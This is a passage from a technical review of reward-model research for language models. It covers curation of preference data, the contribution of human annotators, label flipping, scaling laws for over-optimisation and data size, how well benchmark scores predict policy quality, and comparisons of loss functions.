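Eight rounds of extra data with the original labels added about two points. Adding another 12 million uncurated pairs from Stage 2 left the model no better than the initial seed model. Liu and colleagues found a similar result with public datasets when they trained one reward model on each and another on all of them combined. The model trained on the combined data averaged 68.9 on the seven benchmarks, slightly below the 69.4 from the best single dataset.

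Curated data probably kept helping beyond the first million pairs. In Stage 1, the first million or so pairs raised the average from 71.0 to 79.0, a little over two points per doubling of the data. The released model, trained on 26 million pairs, averages about 86 on the same six scores, so the next 25 million pairs, in Stage 2, came with a further gain of about seven points, or about one and a half per doubling. These rates are rough, because the dataset changed between versions and Stage 2 drew on a different pool with a different labelling procedure.

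The most striking claim in favour of quality is that an 8B model outscored the earlier 70B model after training on about 290,000 pairs, or 1.8% of the 16 million. This supports careful curation, but the gap to close was only two or three points, because the 70B model averages about 73.3 on the six scores and training on the curated seed data alone had already reached 71.0. The 290,000 pairs also came from a pipeline that relied on months of human labelling and on reward models trained on many more pairs, so a team that labelled 290,000 pairs from scratch could not assume the same result.

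Liu and colleagues report diminishing returns beyond this point. They did not train models on random subsets of the final data while holding the labelling procedure fixed. That experiment would give a much better estimate of the effect of the amount of curated data alone.

### What did the human annotators add?

Liu and colleagues tested the parts of the pipeline on the first round only, because repeating all eight rounds for every variant would have taken too long. They prepared several versions of the same random sample of unverified pairs and added each to the seed data. When language models alone filtered the sample, the score rose by only 0.1, which could easily be random variation between runs. Human filtering raised the score by 2.3 over the seed model. Showing the language models similar human-labelled examples raised the score by 0.9 compared with labelling without them.

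A second experiment varied what the human annotators had to work with. The same people labelled three comparable sets of pairs under different conditions, and each set then joined the seed data:

| Annotators' working conditions | Average score | Gain over the seed model |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and two answers only | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Task attributes and a guideline added | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Full protocol, with search engines and language models | 74.2 | 3.2 |

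Before labelling, models trained on the three sets already differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain from unaided annotators could be due to differences between the sets. The gain from the full protocol is large enough to distinguish from those differences.

The 3.2 points reflect the combined effect of people and tools. Part of the advantage over language models alone may come from web search, since Liu and colleagues list search-equipped language models only for the final stage of labelling. In practice, an annotator who sees only the two answers adds little, though many preference datasets were built in roughly that way.

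The comparison with the eight-round baseline is the best evidence that human guidance keeps helping after the first round. By round 8, curation with human guidance scored 4.8 points higher than filtering without it, or 8.5 points higher when both versions included flipped pairs. The comparison probably understates what people contributed, because the baseline reused pairs gathered in the human-guided rounds. It does not cover Stage 2, which added most of the data.

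Liu and colleagues list this dependence on human work as a limitation. They could not afford to run automatic curation at scale with the strongest reasoning models of the time, and suggest that weak judges may explain the 0.1-point result. The early rounds relied on models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.3-70B, and stronger ones might close much of the gap.

### Why flipping the discarded labels helped

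Adding flipped pairs raised the 8B model's average from 85.8 to 88.6, and every one of the seven scores improved. The simplest explanation is that most of the discarded labels were wrong. Liu and colleagues tested this by asking people to judge random samples of the kept and flipped pairs, and repeated the test with weaker filters:

| Reward models used as the filter | People agree with the kept label | People agree with the flipped label |
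|---|---|---|
| Earlier Skywork model, 8B | 69% | 57% |
| Earlier Skywork model, 27B | 72% | 61% |
| Stage 1 model | 78% | 79% |
| Human-verified model | 84% | 88% |
| Stage 1 and human-verified models together | 86% | 92% |

Flipped labels were more reliable than kept ones when both reward models were used, but flipping was only slightly better than chance when the earlier 8B Skywork model was the filter.

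This probably explains why flipping did worse than removal in a broader comparison of cleaning methods. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) tested 13 methods on four preference datasets, training policies on the cleaned data with DPO and scoring their answers with a gold reward model. One method looked for labels that disagreed with a majority of six public reward models. Removing those pairs gave a higher average score than flipping their labels on all four datasets, and flipping did worse than no cleaning on three. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, removal raised the average score from 6.3 to 8.5, while flipping lowered it to 3.2.

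If a filter wrongly flags a pair, removing the pair loses one good example, whereas flipping it adds a bad one, so flipping requires a much more accurate filter. This is consistent with the rounds without human guidance, where flipping made almost no difference. Yeh and Li also trained policies directly instead of reward models, which may explain some of the contrast.

Part of the 2.8-point gain could also come from having more data, since Liu and colleagues did not compare the flipped pairs with an equal number of extra pairs that had passed the filter. They describe the gain as purely empirical and warn that the flipped pool may contain noise or judgements that few people share. They also say that some discarded pairs were neither wrong nor useless.

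If the flipped sample represents all 14 million discarded pairs, the agreement rates imply that people would reject the original label on about 13 million of those and on another 3.6 million of the pairs kept, or roughly 40% of the whole pool. Public labels would then match the judgement of Skywork's annotators only about 59% of the time, close to the 63% agreement that Bai and colleagues found between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. Either careless labelling or different standards could produce such a rate.

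### Do the gains contradict WorldPM?

The score on PPE Preference, which consists of Chatbot Arena votes, rose from 64.2 for the earlier best model to 77.3. Wang and colleagues had used the same votes as one of their subjective tests and saw no steady improvement as they increased their forum data to 15 million pairs.

Wang and colleagues varied the amount of data from one source of labels. Liu and colleagues changed the sources, the labels and the amount, and they plotted progress only as an average over benchmarks. They did not show that accuracy on Arena votes rises steadily with the number of curated pairs. Their finding on uncurated data agrees in part with WorldPM, as they note.

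The source of the labels matters. Reward models trained on a modest number of Chatbot Arena votes predicted Arena voters' preferences better than one trained on far more votes from a different community. Liu and colleagues trained a reward model on each public dataset, and the two that scored highest on PPE Preference, which tests how well a model predicts Arena voters' preferences, had learned from Arena votes. One scored 69.4 after training on about 100,000 votes, and the other scored 67.1 after training on 55,000. A 7B model that Wang and colleagues trained on 800,000 Stack Exchange pairs scored 62.8. The two Arena-trained models did poorly on other benchmarks, averaging about 62 over all seven.

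Matching the source cannot explain the remaining eight points between 69.4 and 77.3. One likely contributor is that Skywork's pairs mostly compare answers written by language models, as PPE Preference does, whereas forum pairs compare answers written by people. Another is that many preferences depend at least partly on correctness. About 75% of the pairs that Liu and colleagues annotated were objective, and Arena users also ask factual and coding questions. A reward model that gets better at spotting errors will agree with those users more often, even if it learns nothing new about their taste. Splitting the PPE Preference results into objective and subjective questions would show how much this matters.

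RMB is weaker evidence about human preferences because its ratings came from GPT-4. GPT-4o helped label Skywork's pairs, so some of the improvement may reflect that the two related models rate responses similarly.

Creative writing is a harder test of taste because both answers can be free of errors. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), from ByteDance and the research group M-A-P, introduced 1,800 pairs of creative texts ranked by expert annotators. The researchers removed texts with factual or grammatical problems and pairs with large differences in length. Four scalar reward models averaged 52.7% accuracy, close to guessing. The earlier 8B Skywork model scored 53.1% in English and 52.0% in Chinese. The earlier 27B model's results are less trustworthy because its English scores nearly match those of an unrelated mathematics reward model in every genre, which looks like a copying error. The study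 did not include the models trained on 26 million pairs. Creative writing makes up only 4.1% of the annotated pairs used to develop them, so they may not do much better.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested the new 8B Llama model on 291 human comparisons of answers that used or ignored an assistant's stored memories of the user. The model agreed with the annotators 52.9% of the time, while always picking the more common verdict would have scored 55.0%. With so few comparisons, the two figures are indistinguishable. The model picked the answer that used the memories in 81.1% of cases, compared with 45.0% for the annotators. When the researchers removed the memories from its input, it picked that answer in only 19.6% of cases. The model did well on benchmarks but poorly at judging when personal information is welcome, a task that its training data probably hardly covered.

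### Does the filter remove legitimate disagreement?

For questions with a correct answer, a label that contradicts a good reward model is usually a mistake, and removing it does little harm. On matters of taste, such a label may reflect a real minority preference. Suppose 70% of people prefer a concise answer to some kind of question and 30% prefer a detailed one. A Bradley-Terry model trained on all their labels should predict a 70% preference for the concise answer. If the filtering models score the concise answer higher, Stage 2 discards the labels favouring the detailed one, and training on the rest pushes the prediction towards 100%. Flipping goes further, because it changes the minority's labels to favour the concise answer.

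The reward model's confidence does not help separate minority views from factual errors. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) trained a Bradley-Terry model on MultiPref, the dataset with four labels per pair, and compared its scores on pairs where annotators agreed and pairs where they did not. The gap between the two responses' scores was similar in both groups, even when the training data included every annotator's label. A filter built from such models can therefore reject both minority views and errors with equal confidence.

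*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) uses the kind of labels that Stage 2 would discard to train a reward model on the preferences of a cultural minority. The method compares the minority's labels with a general reward model's scores and trains only on the pairs where they disagree. This left between a third and a half of the data, and the paper reports that each remaining pair was considerably more useful for training. The method requires knowing which group supplied each label. Public preference datasets rarely record this, so Skywork's pipeline had no easy way to tell a minority view from a mistake.

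The high agreement between annotators and flipped labels does not establish that the original labels were wrong. Skywork's protocol told annotators to follow a guideline for each prompt instead of giving their own opinion, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge may miss minority preferences. Annotators also avoided the most ambiguous pairs in Stage 1. On subjective pairs, people working without language-model tools matched the original human labels only 76% of the time. It would be more informative to have several people relabel a sample of discarded subjective pairs without a guideline. If nearly all of them rejected the original label, it was probably an error, while an even split would suggest that people's preferences really differ.

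Removing conflicting labels is still useful in practice, because Liu and colleagues found in early experiments that mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to rely on superficial features such as text format. Adding a written description of what the user wanted reduced the problem, since two opposite labels can both be right if the users wanted different things. They did not finish this work, but suggest personalised or context-dependent reward models to represent more than one set of preferences.

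The filter also limits how well the curated data can test other objectives. People sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a cycle that no model can reproduce if it gives each response a single score. Stage 2 must discard or flip at least one of these three labels, because they could all match the human-verified model's scores only if A scored higher than itself. Liu and colleagues suggest that researchers could use the same pairs to train models that allow cycles, but the pairs that Stage 2 kept contain no such cycles. A fair comparison between the Bradley-Terry loss and an objective designed for conflicting preferences would need pairs from before the filter, with labels checked in some other way.

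## Does more preference data produce better policies?

More preference data usually helps, but the returns shrink quickly. Under a theoretical limit from September 2026, growing a dataset from 300,000 pairs to 3 million can increase the gain from preference data by only about 8%. There is less evidence from trained policies, and it is mixed. Skywork's reward models trained clearly better policies after their preference data grew from 80,000 pairs to 26 million. But in a study led by the Allen Institute for AI, reward models with very different benchmark scores trained policies of almost equal quality.

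### Over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured when optimising a policy for a higher reward score starts to make its answers worse. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold reward model, in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on 90,000 of these pairs, then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the proxy and gold scores.

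Results on a single prompt can differ greatly from the average. One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the gold model also scored it well, at 0.48. Among 100 answers, the proxy's highest-scoring answer was a muddled sentence about a tornado, which got 0.90 from the proxy and −0.34 from the gold model. Among 30,000 answers, the proxy's highest-scoring answer was a pothole, and the gold score recovered to 0.55.

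Averaged over many prompts, the gold score followed smooth curves:

best-of-N: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and the gold score starts at zero. The coefficient a sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and b sets how soon it starts to fall. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a / (2b), where the gold score is a² / (4b), so a proxy with the same a and half the b allows a peak twice as high. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

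Two different errors produce these curves. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent random noise. Picking the answer with the highest proxy score then partly selects for high noise. If the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, only half of any rise in the proxy score reflects a rise in the gold score. This noise slows the gold score's rise but never reverses it. The gold score declines only when the answers are unlike those in the training data. For example, a proxy trained on ordinary answers may learn that longer is better and keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Gao and colleagues link the noise to a and the unfamiliar answers mostly to b. More pairs of the same kind should therefore reduce the noise, but they may do little about answers that the dataset never covers.

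A KL budget has limits as a safeguard. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N to reach the same gold score, so the same budget allows different amounts of optimisation under the two methods. Adding a KL penalty did not raise the gold score at a given divergence. It only stopped the policy earlier, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Averaging an ensemble of reward models is another possible remedy.

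DPO and similar methods, which train no separate reward model, also over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts in place of a gold score and found that the reinforcement learning formula fitted them well. The best-of-N formula, a quadratic in d, fitted about equally well.

### The missing law for data size

Gao and colleagues could predict the effect of a larger proxy because the coefficients a and b changed smoothly with the number of parameters. They found no comparably clean pattern for the number of comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, more data raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, and larger proxies generally improved faster. The additional data had to be new, since four passes over 2,000 comparisons did no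 better than one, while a single pass over 8,000 different comparisons did much better.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also reports weak evidence that two reward models with the same loss on held-out preference pairs hold up equally well when a policy is optimised against them, even if one reached that loss through more data and the other through a larger model. If this holds generally, developers could use held-out loss to estimate the value of extra pairs without training a policy each time.

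The timing of data collection may also matter. Suppose developers split the optimisation into k rounds and train a new reward model on fresh comparisons before each one. If a and b stay constant and the distances from each round add up to d, the formula for reinforcement learning gives a final gold score b × d × log k higher than a single round would. Four rounds would add about 1.4 × b × d. Gao and colleagues derived this but did not test it. Bai and colleagues used this approach, retraining their policies roughly every week. The millions of pairs used to train WorldPM and Skywork's models instead compare answers that existed before anyone trained a policy on those models' scores.

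### A limit on what M comparisons can achieve

Aouad and colleagues supplied a law for data size by treating the problem as a choice among many answers of unknown quality. Their model has five quantities:

- σ is the standard deviation of answer quality. Each possible answer has a gold reward drawn independently from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ.
- M is the number of labelled comparisons.
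- p is the probability that any given answer is relevant to a given prompt. It is a rough measure of how well comparisons made for one prompt carry over to others.
- K is the KL budget, measured from a starting policy that chooses without any knowledge of the rewards.
- The gain is the expected gold reward of the chosen answer minus μ.

However a developer turns the comparisons into a policy, the gain obeys

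gain ≤ σ × sqrt(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where log is the natural logarithm. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit, so extra data cannot help if the KL budget is too tight, and a looser budget cannot help if there is too little data.

The proof handles the two terms separately. For the KL budget, it uses a standard inequality. The average of any quantity f under a distribution P is at most KL(P, Q) plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under another distribution Q. Let P describe the trained policy's choices and Q the starting policy's, and let f be t × (reward of the chosen answer − μ), for any positive t. The starting policy chooses blindly, so its rewards follow the original bell curve, and the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing everything by t gives

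gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = sqrt(2K)/σ, where it equals σ × sqrt(2K).

For the data, the proof counts answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the labels carry no information about any others, whose expected reward remains μ. The policy therefore cannot do better than to find the best answer that someone has compared and that is relevant to the prompt. On average there are at most 2pM such answers. The exponential of the largest value in a set is no greater than the sum of the exponentials of all of them, which leads to

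gain ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2

This has the same form as before, with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K. The best t gives σ × sqrt(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

The table shows how slowly the limit rises when every comparison is relevant to every prompt (p = 1) and the KL budget is loose enough not to matter:

| Comparisons | Limit on the gain, in units of σ |
|---|---|
| 80,000 | 4.90 |
| 300,000 | 5.16 |
| 3 million | 5.59 |
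| 26 million | 5.96 |

Increasing the dataset from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million raises the limit by 8%. Increasing it 325-fold, as Skywork did from its seed set to its final dataset, raises the limit by 22%. The calculation compares datasets with equally good labels, so it leaves out whatever Skywork gained by correcting its labels.

A KL budget must be very large before it stops limiting the gain. Best-of-N has a KL divergence of log N − (N − 1)/N, so a developer would have to choose among about 1.6 million answers to each prompt to reach the 13.3 that 300,000 comparisons would support at p = 1. With 8,192 answers, the divergence is 8.0, which caps the gain at 4.0σ regardless of the amount of preference data.

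### How well the law fits

Aouad and colleagues tested the law in their experiment with a 70B gold model and proxies of 0.6B to 4B, increasing the data from 600 to 300,000 pairs. The prompts came from Chatbot Arena, and a 4B policy wrote the answers. Each proxy then chose among N answers to each of 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192, and the researchers recorded its highest average gold score at any N.

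The R² of 0.97 to 0.99 for the square root of log M came from noiseless labels. When the researchers drew the labels at random from Bradley-Terry probabilities, which reversed 33.6% of them, R² fell slightly, to about 0.95 for the smallest proxy and 0.95 to 0.96 for the middle one. They did not test the largest proxy with noisy labels.

The evidence for the exact formula is weaker than these figures suggest, partly because each fit uses only ten reward models. For the 0.6B proxy, the plain logarithm of M fitted just as well as the square root of the logarithm (0.990 against 0.992 without noise, and 0.954 against 0.951 with it), and no statistical test could separate the two. The noiseless results for the larger proxies favoured the square root of the logarithm, though. Growth in proportion to M, or to the square root of M, fitted far worse in every setting, so the finding of strongly diminishing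 returns is secure.

The choice between the two formulas matters only moderately for planning. Under the square-root formula, growing the dataset from 300,000 to 26 million pairs would add 57% as much improvement as growing it from 600 to 300,000 pairs. The figure is 72% under the plain logarithm.

These results still come from a simulation. The gold model both labelled the pairs and judged the outcome, so no labels came from people with different standards. Aouad and colleagues also didn't train a policy. They used only best-of-N and a reweighting of the 8,192 existing answers that imitates what reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would ideally produce. Real training also has to find good answers, and it can drift towards text that the original policy would hardly ever write, where over-optimisation is most likely. Both this study and the one by Gao and colleagues used scalar reward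 models, so generative ones may scale differently.

### Does the limit leave room for better objectives?

Under the model's assumptions, no method of fitting the proxy, whatever its loss function, can push the gain above the limit. The choice of objective may still matter, because the theorem does not show that a Bradley-Terry reward model comes close to that limit. A neural network trained on ordinary preference pairs could fall well short.

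Aouad and colleagues prove that a policy can come fairly close to the limit, but with an unusual dataset. For M comparisons, they take about sqrt(2M) answers and compare every pair, so 300,000 comparisons cover 774 answers. When labels are noisy, they rank the answers by the share of comparisons each one wins. For very large datasets and KL budgets, the gain from this procedure is within a factor of sqrt(2), or 1.41, of the limit. For datasets of ordinary size, the guarantee is much looser because its leading constant is below 0.1. The proof therefore leaves a wide range in which one objective could beat another.

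Such differences would be valuable even if they didn't change the shape of the curve, because adding data improves policies so slowly. If gains follow the curve of the limit with p = 1, an objective that raised the gain by 8% at 300,000 pairs would match the gain from ten times as much data. One that raised it by 20% would match the gain from about 350 times as much.

The theorem assumes that each answer's quality is independent of every other's, so comparing two poems gives no information about a third. In the experiment, no answer appeared in more than one comparison. Under the theorem's assumptions, such labels could show only that an answer had beaten one rival. The better of two random draws from a bell curve exceeds the mean by 0.56σ on average, so the gain could never pass 0.56σ, even with billions of pairs. A curve that keeps rising like the square root of log M must therefore come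 from something the theorem leaves out. The obvious candidate is generalisation, in which the reward model learns features that many answers share, such as a correct calculation or a clear structure, and recognises them in new answers.

The quantity p represents this effect only crudely. It appears in the limit as the product pM, so making each comparison relevant to ten times as many prompts changes the limit as much as collecting ten times as many comparisons. A loss function or regulariser could help a reward model learn features that transfer better, while a training method that relied on superficial features such as length could make transfer worse. All the proxies in this experiment used the Bradley-Terry loss, so the results cannot show whether another objective would produce a higher or steeper curve.

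The theory also simplifies by assuming that rewards follow a bell curve. Gold rewards for four of the test prompts all had a longer tail of bad answers than of good ones. If that is typical, choosing among very many answers improves the result less than the theory allows.

### Do benchmark scores predict policy quality?

Outside simulations there is no gold model, so developers choose reward models largely by their benchmark scores. Liu and colleagues compared 31 leading open reward models and found that, overall, models with higher RewardBench scores also scored higher on newer benchmarks. But among models that scored between about 80 and the low 90s on RewardBench, a higher score could come with better, worse or unchanged scores on the others. Correlations between individual benchmarks were often weak. Sixteen of the top 20 models on RewardBench also shared a base model or had very similar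 training data.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), which introduced PPE, reports that among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse policies.

The results in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) seem to contradict this picture. For 17 reward models that the team trained, scores on RewardBench 2 had correlations of 0.89 to 0.97 with scores on RewardBench, RM-Bench and both parts of PPE. But the 17 included very poor models, some trained on deliberately reversed labels, which any benchmark can separate from good ones. Without the three weakest, the correlation with PPE Preference falls from 0.89 to 0.46. The lower figure is more relevant to developers, who choose among good models. Scores on the two versions of RewardBench also agreed less well for other teams' models than for the team's own, possibly because some teams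 had tuned their models to the first version.

RewardBench 2 scores predicted best-of-N results well. Malik and colleagues used a policy from Tulu 3, the Allen Institute's open model family, to write 16 answers to each prompt in seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction following. Then 113 reward models each chose an answer to every prompt. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the average scores of the answers they chose. The researchers deliberately picked a fairly weak policy because stronger ones got so many of the 16 answers right that the choice of reward model mattered less, which made the results hard to interpret.

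Reinforcement learning gave a different result. Malik and colleagues trained the same Tulu policy separately with each of 17 reward models, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The table shows six of these reward models. The last column gives the trained policy's average score on nine tests, on which the policy scored 54.1 before PPO. The best-of-16 scores come from a different set of tests, so they are comparable only with each other.

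| Reward model's backbone and training pairs | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu, with Tulu and Skywork pairs | 68.0 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu, with Tulu pairs | 55.5 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu, with Tulu pairs, three passes | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu, weakest control model | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Tulu, with Skywork pairs only | 65.8 | 49.2 | 58.5 |
| Llama Instruct, with Tulu and Skywork pairs | 72.6 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

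A very bad reward model ruined the policy, but above a modest level of accuracy, higher RewardBench 2 scores did not produce better policies. Nine reward models with Tulu backbones and training prompts like those used in PPO scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on RewardBench 2, yet the policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. Across these nine models, RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.71 with best-of-16 results and −0.26 with PPO results.

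The KL penalty might explain part of the plateau, since it limits how far the policy can move and so keeps it from making full use of a better reward model. It is probably not the whole explanation, because best-of-16 sampling still showed differences between the same reward models at a divergence of only 1.8. Preference training may also have had little room left to raise scores on these tests. A Tulu policy trained with DPO on the same preference data scored 60.3, very close to the plateau.

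A mismatch between the reward model and the policy did more harm than low reward-model accuracy. The reward model that scored best on both RewardBench 2 and best-of-16 had a Llama Instruct backbone, and it barely improved the Tulu policy. Loosening the KL penalty did not close the gap. Performance also fell, though by less, when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's recipe to their own policy's model family instead of downloading the finished model.

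Malik and colleagues do not establish why training suffers when the reward model and the policy come from different model families. In a separate test, reward models scored answers from their own backbone's family slightly higher than other reward models did. A reward model from another family might therefore train the policy towards habits that do not suit it. Benchmarks cannot detect this because they use a fixed set of answers and involve no policy. They also mostly ignore the size of the gaps between answers' scores, although Malik and colleagues cite earlier work in which the variance of a reward model's scores affected how well it trained a policy.

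### Policies trained with Skywork's reward models

Liu and colleagues ran the closest test of larger preference datasets. They trained two policies with reinforcement learning, one using an old Skywork reward model and the other using a new one. The table gives each policy's average on four benchmarks of open-ended requests (MT-Bench, WildBench and two versions of ArenaHard). The second column repeats the reward model's average on the seven benchmark scores.

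| Reward model used for training | Its benchmark average | Llama-3.1-8B policy | Qwen2.5-7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, supervised fine-tuning only | n/a | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| Earlier Skywork model, 8B | 69.1 | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| Earlier Skywork model, 27B | 71.2 | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| New model, Qwen3 4B | 77.8 | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| New model, Llama 8B | 85.8 | 40.9 | 52.3 |

The two 8B reward models share a backbone, so comparing them comes closest to isolating the effect of the new data. Replacing the 80,000 seed pairs with 26 million curated ones improved the Llama policy by 9.3 points and the Qwen policy by 6.4. Both policies then scored about a point above Meta's and Alibaba's official instruction-tuned versions. With the earlier 8B reward model, the Llama policy had scored below the version that received only supervised fine-tuning.

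Here the four reward models ranked in the same order by benchmark score and by policy performance. Four models are too few to establish a general relationship, and Liu and colleagues report a single score per policy, without repeated runs. Still, these policies' scores differ by much more than the 1.2-point spread among the nine Tulu policies.

A mismatch between model families also caused no obvious harm. The new Llama-based reward model trained the best Qwen policy, and the Qwen-based one improved the Llama policy by 5 points over supervised fine-tuning. This may be because the training prompts came from Skywork's own preference pool, so they resembled the new reward models' training data. The tests also differ from those of Malik and colleagues, who averaged over tasks that include mathematics and factual knowledge, where a policy must give the right answer. Language models grade the answers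 on all four of Skywork's benchmarks and also helped label the 26 million pairs, so part of the improvement may reflect preferences that the graders and labellers share.

Best-of-N results also favoured the new reward models. On the five PPE Correctness tasks, accuracy kept rising with the number of candidate answers for every new model, except on one task for a 1.7-billion-parameter model. This is only mild evidence that the models resist over-optimisation, because PPE supplies 32 answers per prompt, equivalent to a KL divergence of 2.5, whereas Gao and colleagues went up to 10.

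The policy results don't show how much of the improvement came from the number of pairs, because the new dataset also had better labels and covered more kinds of request, and Liu and colleagues trained no policies with reward models from intermediate stages. Their benchmark experiments suggest that better labels account for much of it, since adding millions of uncurated pairs hardly helped. A direct test would be to train one policy against reward models built from 300,000, 3 million and 26 million curated pairs, with the same backbone and KL budget each time. If the 2026 law holds in real training, each increase in pairs should bring a gain of less than a tenth, which the test could easily miss without several runs per reward model.

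## Does changing the loss help when the pairs stay the same?

Changing the loss usually helps only a little when the pairs stay the same. In the largest comparison on general preference data, with about 80,000 pairs, the plain Bradley-Terry loss scored highest, and four of the seven alternatives came within half a point of it. Other experiments found larger gains, mainly in role play and code, but their Bradley-Terry baselines were weak or their tests suited the alternative. None of these experiments used close to 26 million pairs, so a forecast for that scale has to be based on how each loss works.

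All the losses in this section train the reward model to give each answer a single score. They differ in how they penalise errors, and therefore in which pairs influence training most.

### How each loss treats a pair

The Bradley-Terry loss is −log sigmoid(d), where d is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's. Each alternative addresses a different fault in this loss.

- **Margin loss**, −log sigmoid(d − m). Bradley-Terry treats "slightly better" and "much better" alike. Meta's Llama 2 team subtracted a margin m, so that a clearly better answer has to win by more.
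- **Strength-weighted loss**, −w × log sigmoid(d). This addresses the same fault by giving strong preferences a larger weight w.
- **Hinge loss**, max(0, m − d). Bradley-Terry keeps widening the gap on pairs that the model already ranks correctly. The hinge loss stops once the gap reaches m.
- **Focal loss**, −(1 − sigmoid(d))^γ × log sigmoid(d). Easy pairs can outnumber hard ones and dominate training. The extra factor, borrowed from image classification, shrinks their share.
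- **Margin squared error**, (d − m)². This aims for a gap of exactly m and penalises wider gaps as well as narrower ones.
- **Tempered log loss**, (1 − sigmoid(d)^(1−t)) / (1 − t), with t below zero. The Bradley-Terry penalty for a confident error has no upper limit, whereas this one does.

The table applies them to the two replies to the nervous presenter, where the warm reply leads by 0.8. For illustration, m is 1, w is 3, γ is 2 and t is −1. The "pull" is how strongly training on a pair widens its gap. The last column gives the gap that minimises the average loss when 70 of 100 annotators prefer the same answer.

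| Loss | Loss at gap 0.8 | Pull at gap 3 | Pull at gap 0.8 | Pull at gap −3 | Best gap, 70% majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Margin | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 1.43 |
| Strength-weighted | 1.11 | 0.14 | 0.93 | 2.86 | 0.85 |
| Hinge | 0.20 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Focal | 0.04 | 0.0003 | 0.08 | 1.13 | 0.32 |
| Margin squared error | 0.04 | −4 | 0.40 | 8 | 0.40 |
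| Tempered log | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.002 | No limit |

The pulls matter more than the loss values in the first column, which are not comparable because each loss has its own scale. Under Bradley-Terry, a label that contradicts a confident prediction has about 20 times the pull of a label that confirms one. Under the focal loss, the ratio is about 3,600, so a few mislabelled pairs could dominate training. Under the tempered log loss, the contradicting label has only a twentieth of the confirming label's pull. This protects the model from annotators' mistakes, but it also makes the model slow to correct confident predictions that are wrong.

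Every loss in the table ranks the majority's answer first, so choosing a different one would not affect best-of-N on this pair. Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the gap. With the KL coefficient β at 0.1, a gap of 0.85 multiplies the odds of the better answer by almost 5,000, while a gap of 0.32 multiplies them by about 24. A developer can offset a uniform change of scale by adjusting β. The hinge loss, however, gives a 51% majority and a 99% majority the same gap of 1, and adjusting β cannot recover the difference between them.

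### Skywork's comparison of eight losses

For the first Skywork-Reward report, Liu and colleagues trained a Gemma-2-27B backbone on the same 80,000 pairs with eight different losses. Besides Bradley-Terry and four of the alternatives above, they tried three more:

- Bradley-Terry with a temperature, −log sigmoid(d / T), which changes how sharply the predicted probability responds to the gap.
- A focal loss with a penalty, which keeps the full Bradley-Terry loss for pairs in the wrong order and reduces it quickly once the order is right.
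- Cross-entropy, −log sigmoid(r(chosen)) − log(1 − sigmoid(r(rejected))), which classifies each answer separately as a winner or a loser.

These are the RewardBench results:

| Loss | Average | Chat | Harder chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 93.8 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 |
| Bradley-Terry with temperature | 93.7 | 94.3 | 91.7 | 92.7 | 96.3 |
| Focal | 93.6 | 94.3 | 91.8 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
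| Focal with penalty | 93.4 | 93.9 | 91.5 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
| Hinge | 93.3 | 94.1 | 90.2 | 92.6 | 96.3 |
| Tempered log | 92.9 | 96.4 | 87.4 | 91.8 | 96.2 |
| Margin squared error | 92.3 | 90.2 | 89.0 | 93.3 | 96.7 |
| Cross-entropy | 87.6 | 74.9 | 87.3 | 94.0 | 94.5 |

Bradley-Terry ranks first overall because of its score on ordinary chat. Averaged over the other three categories, it scores 93.2, behind the temperature variant at 93.6 and the two focal losses at 93.4 and 93.3. On reasoning, six of the seven alternatives score higher.

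The temperature result gives a rough idea of how much of these score differences is chance. A network can undo a temperature by multiplying all its scores by T, which leaves every ranking unchanged. The two versions therefore have the same best solution and differ only in the path training takes. Yet the temperature variant scored 1.5 points lower on chat, about the same drop as with the focal and hinge losses.

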